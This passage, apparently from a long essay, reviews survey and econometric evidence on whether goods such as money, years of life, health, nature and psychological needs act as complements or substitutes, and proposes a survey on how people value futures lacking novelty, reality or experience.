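Money and years of life look like substitutes when people stand to gain them and complements when people stand to lose them. Of the 98 participants, 53 showed both patterns. People who saw the same question twice chose the same way 77% of the time, so the answers were not random.

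It would be strange if two goods really switched from substitutes to complements at exactly the starting level the experimenters chose. A simpler explanation is that people like to be sure of gaining something and to have a chance of losing nothing. Spreading the gains guarantees a gain, while combining the losses gives an even chance of avoiding both.

But that explanation should apply equally when both changes are in money, and in that case people split about evenly over whether to combine losses. They were keener to combine a loss of money with a loss of years of life. With gains, they were slightly less keen to spread the changes when one was in money and the other in years of life. Mixing the goods therefore moved people towards the all-or-nothing option for both gains and losses. This suggests that money and years of life are at least poorer substitutes for each other than one sum of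 money is for another, as one would expect.

The result for gains doesn't even exclude a strict product. Suppose that the value of a life is money times years. Relative to the starting point, €44,000 more multiplies this value by 1.183 and seven more years multiply it by 1.175, so the interaction contrast is

0.183 × 0.175 = 0.032

The all-or-nothing gamble is better by half the contrast, or 1.6% of the starting value, but a little caution reverses the choice. A person whose relative risk aversion (a standard measure of caution) is above 1 will spread the gains, even though each good is worthless to them without the other. In the experiment, people who disliked risk in money or in years were also more likely to be correlation averse.

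Other researchers have applied such tests to different goods. *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* reports that people were, on average, correlation averse about outcomes at different times. In *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, Ebert and Kuilen (2015) paired a person's own wealth either with waiting time or with another person's wealth. A dislike of inequality complicates the second pairing, because it gives people a reason to prefer that both be rich or both be poor.

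People most clearly prefer all-or-nothing gambles when the stakes are length of life and chronic illness. Attema and colleagues report from earlier studies that people typically prefer a gamble between a long life without pain and a short life with pain to a gamble between a long life with pain and a short life without pain. This makes sense, because a longer life gives you more time to enjoy being free of pain. Health has no value if you have no time left to live, so length of life is a strictly necessary condition for the value of health, and nearly everybody accepts this. Like consciousness in the earlier formula, length of life adds nothing by itself but multiplies what is there.

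### Is money worth less to people in poor health?

Researchers can also look for interaction by comparing how much an extra euro of spending adds to the well-being of sick and healthy people. Economists call this amount the *marginal utility of consumption*. If it is lower in poor health, health and spending are complements. Older estimates of the marginal utility of the sick range from 8% to 155% of that of the healthy.

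The best-known modern study is Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo's *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (2013). They used a long-running survey of older Americans to compare how much happiness fell, at different incomes, as people developed chronic diseases. A larger fall among the rich would mean that extra money adds less to happiness when people are ill. They estimated that marginal utility is 10% to 25% lower when the number of chronic diseases is one standard deviation higher.

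Leive and Sun (2025), in *Fit to consume*, reached the same conclusion from what people buy. They used monthly reports of spending and illness from 12,742 people in Singapore, aged 45 to 75. When a person's health fell by one standard deviation, they spent about 10% less on things other than durable goods and medical care. Spending on meals out and holidays fell especially sharply. A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the drop, because people with more in their medical savings accounts cut back by a similar amount. After allowing for people's attitudes to risk and their uncertainty about the future, Leive and Sun estimate that marginal utility is 3.5% higher for each standard deviation of better health.

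German data point the other way. Kanninen, Böckerman and Suoniemi (2026), in *Income–Well-Being Gradient in Sickness and Health*, compared the life satisfaction of the same workers in years when they were and were not off sick for more than six weeks. They had about 56,000 healthy years and 11,000 sick ones. In their model, being sick resembles losing a fixed sum of money θ:

u(income when sick) = u(income − θ when healthy)

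An extra euro matters more to poorer people, so it also matters more to the sick. Sickness lowered satisfaction at a given income, but it did so less at higher incomes, as though money made up for some of the harm. Health and money are therefore substitutes.

These results may conflict because money buys so many different goods. Someone who can no longer walk far has less use for a hiking holiday and more use for a stairlift. In *Heterogeneity in State-Dependent Utility*, Brown, Goda and McGarry (2016) asked people directly how they valued money in different states of health, and the answers varied widely. People valued money more with a disability that would stop them working than with one that would require long-term care. *At home versus in a nursing home*, by Achou, De Donder and colleagues, found that extra spending is worth more to people who receive long-term care at home. There may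 be no single answer for health and money, just as the flat-hunter from earlier had one pair of complements and one pair of substitutes.

### One number read in opposite ways

The answer can also depend on the choice of model. In *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, Kools and Knoef used a European survey that asks people whether their household can make ends meet. They found that people need about 13.3% more income after their health worsens to be as satisfied with their finances as before. They concluded that the marginal utility of consumption is 28.4% higher for people who have trouble with everyday activities such as dressing, which makes health and money substitutes.

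One can get from one figure to the other by assuming that each euro does only 1/1.133 as much for a sick person, and that relative risk aversion is 3. Marginal utility then rises by a factor of

1.133² = 1.284

With a relative risk aversion of 1, the same 13.3% would imply no change at all.

In *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) used the same survey, with 17,931 people aged 65 and over in 15 countries. They found that people in poor health need 2% to 18% more income on average, depending on the measure of health. But they read this need as a sign that health and money are *complements*. In their model, poor health multiplies the utility of spending by a constant, so if a sick person needs more money to get the same utility, the constant must be below 1. They conclude that health and money are complements for most people and substitutes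 only for those with incomes above about €18,000, €27,000 or €45,000 a year, depending on the measure of health.

This conclusion depends on the unit of money, because the model uses the logarithm of spending, which is positive only when spending is above 1. That is true of the amounts in euros, but in millions of euros the logarithms would be negative, and the same need for extra income would imply that health and money are substitutes. De Donder and colleagues' regression also shows that satisfaction rises slightly faster with income among people in poor health. The slope is about 9% steeper when health is measured by daily activities.

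The estimates therefore differ in direction, but the recent ones all show a modest interaction. Even if one standard deviation of illness lowers the value of an extra euro by 25%, three quarters of that value remains. The 25% figure is an average for people with ordinary chronic illnesses, so it doesn't show what money would be worth to someone with almost no health left.

### Can consumption replace nature?

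Environmental economists ask whether people who are getting richer can be compensated for losing forests, clean rivers or wildlife. They often use the family of rules with an elasticity of substitution σ. If C is consumption and E is the amount of nature, the most someone would pay for a little more nature is proportional to

(C/E)^(1/σ)

When consumption rises by 1% and nature stays the same, willingness to pay for nature rises by (1/σ)%. Researchers can therefore estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, by comparing what richer and poorer people would pay. Surveys usually find that willingness to pay rises less than proportionally with income, which implies that σ is above 1. In that case, nature and consumption are complements, but neither is strictly necessary.

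How much that helps depends on the exact figure and on how much weight nature has.

| Rise in willingness to pay when consumption rises 1% | Elasticity of substitution | Value left without nature, if its weight is a half | If its weight is a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 0.8% | 1.25 | 3% | 59% |
| 0.9% | 1.11 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1% or more | 1 or below | 0% | 0% |

The difference between 0.8% and 1% could easily be a survey error, since people find it hard to put a price on a forest. But with a weight of a tenth, that difference determines whether most of the value is kept or none of it. These surveys usually cover modest changes, such as a somewhat cleaner river, and the respondents all have plenty of nature left.

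### Data from the middle of the range

Almost any evidence of this kind has the same weakness. We can see it by comparing what different rules imply for two equally important goods when one is at half its best level and when it is absent.

| Rule for two goods | One good at half | One good absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 75% | 50% |
| Elasticity of 2 | 73% | 25% |
| Elasticity of 1.25 | 72% | 3% |
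| Geometric mean | 71% | 0% |
| Gate at 0.2 | 75% | 0% |

A survey would have to be very precise to distinguish 71% from 75%, and no amount of precision at that level could distinguish the mean from the gate. Similarly, *Deriving utility scores for co-morbid conditions* considers a rule that multiplies the scores of two illnesses. If each illness alone leaves 90% of full health, the rule gives 81% for both together, while subtracting both losses from full health gives 80%. If each leaves 40%, the rule gives 16%, while subtracting both losses gives −20%.

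In the Dutch questions that combined money and years, nobody had to imagine having less than €210,000 or fewer than 34 years to live. The studies of illness and money compare people who all have some health and some income.

The Health Utilities Index is the main exception, because its worst levels include total blindness. Respondents' answers about those levels count against the idea that losing any important good leaves nothing of value. But respondents imagined going blind themselves, in a world where their families and doctors could still see. They did not score a world in which nobody had ever seen anything, which is closer to Yudkowsky's examples of an entire future without novelty or experience.

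## What people say about good lives and good worlds

Surveys about whole lives and societies cover many goods besides health and money. But most ask about small changes or about one good at a time, so we can't tell from the answers how much value would remain if a good disappeared.

### Surveys that add the goods up

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gathered 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. They then asked 4,608 American adults to make online choices between two options that differed in two, three, four or six aspects. Each of these aspects would be slightly, somewhat or much higher under one option for the next four years. Some choices were about the respondent's own life, and others were votes on policies for the whole nation.

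The researchers gave each aspect a score for how much it influenced people's choices. In personal choices, the overall well-being of oneself and one's family scored highest at 0.46, being a good person and living by one's values scored 0.40, and power over other people scored lowest. In votes on policy, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power scored highest at 0.39.

The formula behind these scores adds up the aspects and has no term for combinations. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that utility is roughly linear near a person's present situation, so that they could ask about a few aspects at a time. The survey therefore estimates weights for a sum without testing whether a sum is right. Its data could hardly be used for that test, because the 113 personal aspects form 6,328 pairs and, if the four question lengths were equally common, a typical pair appeared together in favour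 of the same option only about 20 times.

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, far more detailed survey. It uses 574,282 choices by 896 people. They first rated their present level of 126 aspects from 0 to 100, then chose between options such as four more points of one aspect and six more of another. Parents valued a point of "your children's health" about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. A point of life satisfaction was worth about twice the average.

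These changes were never larger than eight points, and for changes this small, even a strict product behaves almost like a sum. Suppose the value of a life is the product of two aspects that both stand at 60. Raising either one to 64 adds 240, and raising both adds 496. The interaction accounts for only 16 of that, or about 3%. If both aspects rose from 0 to 100, the interaction would account for the whole gain. So the figure of 67 measures how much parents care about a small change in their children's health, but not whether the rest of the parents' lives would be worth anything without that health.

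### Balance among psychological needs

According to self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec (2006) tested whether it matters how evenly people satisfy these needs. They compared each person's satisfaction within each pair of needs, and counted smaller differences as better balance. In four studies, people with more balanced satisfaction reported higher well-being than people with the same total satisfaction spread less evenly. The pattern also appeared in daily reports and in reports by other people.

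This is evidence against adding up the raw levels, but it doesn't show that the needs are complements. As with well-rounded lives, a sum of square roots favours balance just as a product does. To tell these rules apart, researchers have to check whether more autonomy does more good for people who also have plenty of competence.

Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Are Basic Psychological Needs Necessary?*, tested necessity more directly. They surveyed 550 people in Germany once, and 417 people in Britain and the United States at intervals, about needs at work, motivation, vigour and life satisfaction. They used Dul's necessary condition analysis, which looks for an absence of people who score low on a need but high on an outcome. The results generally supported the idea that the needs are necessary, most clearly for vigour and for enjoying work for its own sake.

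An additive rule can also leave that corner empty. If well-being is the mean of three needs, each scored from 0 to 1, someone whose first need is completely unmet can't score above 0.67. High well-being then requires every need to be at least partly met, even though losing one lowers the score by at most 0.33. On a graph of well-being against one need, the empty corner covers one sixth of the area under the mean rule and half under the product rule. An empty corner is therefore weak evidence for fragility unless it is very large.

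### How much of each good people want

Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, tested whether people want as much as possible of anything good when nothing stands in the way. They asked 2,392 people in nine nations, and then 6,239 people in 27, to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people typically wanted only about 70 to 80 of each personal good, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. Many more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness. The researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives a median ideal IQ of about 130. As Hornsey and colleagues had predicted, personal ideals were lower in cultures that emphasise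 contradiction and change. Ideals for society, such as equality of opportunity, did not differ between cultures, as Medical Xpress (2018) reports.

If 75 is the best level of happiness, then a life at 75 gets a full score for happiness, and 100 would be too high. Yudkowsky's account of novelty also has an intermediate best level. But the ratings only show which level people think is best, not how much worse they think the other levels are. Two people who both choose 75 might disagree completely about how bad a life with no happiness would be.

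People's answers about how long they want to live suggest that years and youth are complements, because extra years seem to be worth more to people who stay young. On average, people wanted to live to 90. When they imagined a pill that would keep them young for ever, the median answer was 120, only a few decades more.

### Leaving the experience machine

Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% refused in a study by the philosopher Dan Weijers and 71% in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. These refusals might show that people value contact with reality, or that they dislike leaving the life they have, which is how Weijers explains them in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*.

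The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question to find out. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want him to unplug you. De Brigard told different students different things about the real life that awaited them.

| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
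| --- | --- |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing said about it | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality were strictly necessary for a good life, people should leave the machine for any real life worth living. Most would rather stay than go to prison, though some may think life in prison isn't worth living. Half would stay even if they would be wealthy artists in real life. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) attributes these answers to a preference for the status quo and a dislike of risk.

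That can't be the whole explanation, because 54% would leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Many of them must have cared that the other life was real. People might also stay out of loyalty rather than inertia, since anyone who unplugs loses everyone they have ever known.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove these influences. One version, still about the respondent's own life but with fewer distractions, raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Another was about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, so neither option was his status quo. That version raised the share by 40 points, to a little over half. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* presents evidence against the claim that philosophers' training protects them from such influences.

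These experiments are evidence against the view that nearly everyone considers a feeling worthless without its object. They can't show what fraction of its worth the feeling keeps, because a prison and a villa in Monaco differ in much more than enjoyment.

### A public index that began to multiply

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme changed how its Human Development Index combines a country's scores on three dimensions, each from 0 to 1. It switched from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, asks how the switch changed what each dimension contributes. Under the new formula, a small gain raises the index most in the dimension where a country scores lowest.

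An imaginary poor country scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.5 for schooling and 0.05 for income. Its health service then collapses, and its life expectancy score falls to 0.4, while slow growth raises its income score to 0.07. The table also includes a milder form of complementarity, with an elasticity of 2.

| Rule | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old index (arithmetic mean) | 0.350 | 0.323 |
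| Elasticity of 2 | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| New index (geometric mean) | 0.232 | 0.241 |

On the scales used in 2010, this country has lost more than six years of life expectancy and gained about $31 per person a year, yet its score on the new index has risen. Ravallion warned in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that a poor country's score could improve in this way even as its health care collapsed. The published version adds Ravallion's calculation that the index now valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

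One reply is that the general idea behind the change was still right. Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, argues for some complementarity between income, health and education, because balanced development matters to both societies and individuals. He holds that this need not lower the priority of lives in poor countries. The middle row of the table partly supports him, because under a milder rule the goods are still complements and the country still gets worse.

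Ravallion proposed replacing the index with one from a family that the economist Satya Chakravarty had developed. Another reply, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that these indices have more sensible trade-offs but rank countries less sensibly, and shows how to build an index that avoids both faults.

Part of the trouble also came from the index's zero point for income, $163 a year, which a World Bank blog post argues was too high. With a zero point of $100, which the agency later adopted, the imaginary country's new index would fall from 0.308 to 0.300. A product is very sensitive to the choice of zero. Anyone who multiplies the attributes of a future has to say what would count as no novelty, and a slightly different answer could reverse some rankings.

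### Asking about whole futures

These studies are evidence of what people believe about value, mostly in lives and countries like their own. Yudkowsky's thesis is about human values, so these beliefs bear on it directly even if, as a hedonist can reply, most people are mistaken about the experience machine. But the questions have to be about the right cases, and participants in the studies above were not asked to score a future that lacks one good and then a future that lacks two.

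A survey that did so could describe eight futures, one for each way of including or leaving out novelty, contact with real things and experience. Respondents would use gambles to score them on the scale described earlier, with a painless extinction several centuries from now at 0 and the best future at 1. For a future worse than extinction, they would consider a gamble that gives the best future with chance *q* and the bad future otherwise. When that gamble is exactly as good as extinction, the bad future's score is

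v = −q / (1 − q)

A respondent who uses the shifted sum would score a future that lacks two goods at −1, and so would give *q* = 1/2. A respondent who multiplies would say that this future is no worse than extinction. The interaction contrast for any pair of goods can then be calculated from the scores.

Bias is a harder problem for the survey than sample size. If answers vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each person's errors are independent, about 415 respondents would be enough to estimate the average contrast to within 0.05.

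As in the health surveys, inattention could make goods look like complements even if people thought their values added. In Benjamin and colleagues' 2012 survey, the range of the aspects' scores was roughly half as wide in questions with six aspects as in questions with two. As a control, a survey could also ask about two distant galaxies staying empty, separately and together. If the answers about that pair also show an interaction, inattention is probably the cause.

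Respondents may also count the same loss twice. Someone who hears that a future lacks experience may assume that it also lacks real friendship, so removing contact with reality takes away little more. Benjamin and colleagues proposed detecting such overlap by comparing a joint improvement in two aspects with the two separate improvements. When the changes are small, halving them halves the discrepancy from overlap but cuts the discrepancy from a true interaction to about a quarter. The survey should therefore include slight and moderate shortfalls as well as complete losses. These intermediate levels would also help distinguish a product from a gate.

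A survey could also reverse the starting point, as De Brigard did, by telling half the respondents that humanity is on course for the best future but might lose novelty, and the other half that it is on course for a future without novelty but might gain it. If the two groups' scores differ much, the scores reflect the starting point as well as the future. To separate complementarity from attitudes to risk, some questions could use the two distant worlds described earlier instead of gambles. Respondents should also be able to say that a question makes no sense to them, as in the 2025 survey by Benjamin and colleagues, because some will deny that anything could make discoveries without experiencing them.

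The results should include each person's pattern of answers as well as the average. Suppose that 60% of people add the three goods with equal weights and 40% think that losing any one leaves nothing of value. On average, a future that lacks one good would score 0.4 and a future that lacks two would score 0.2. Someone who saw only these averages could conclude that people regard the goods as moderate complements, when none of them do. It would also matter whether people keep their answers once they see the implications, such as how much extinction risk they have agreed to accept to avoid a future without novelty.
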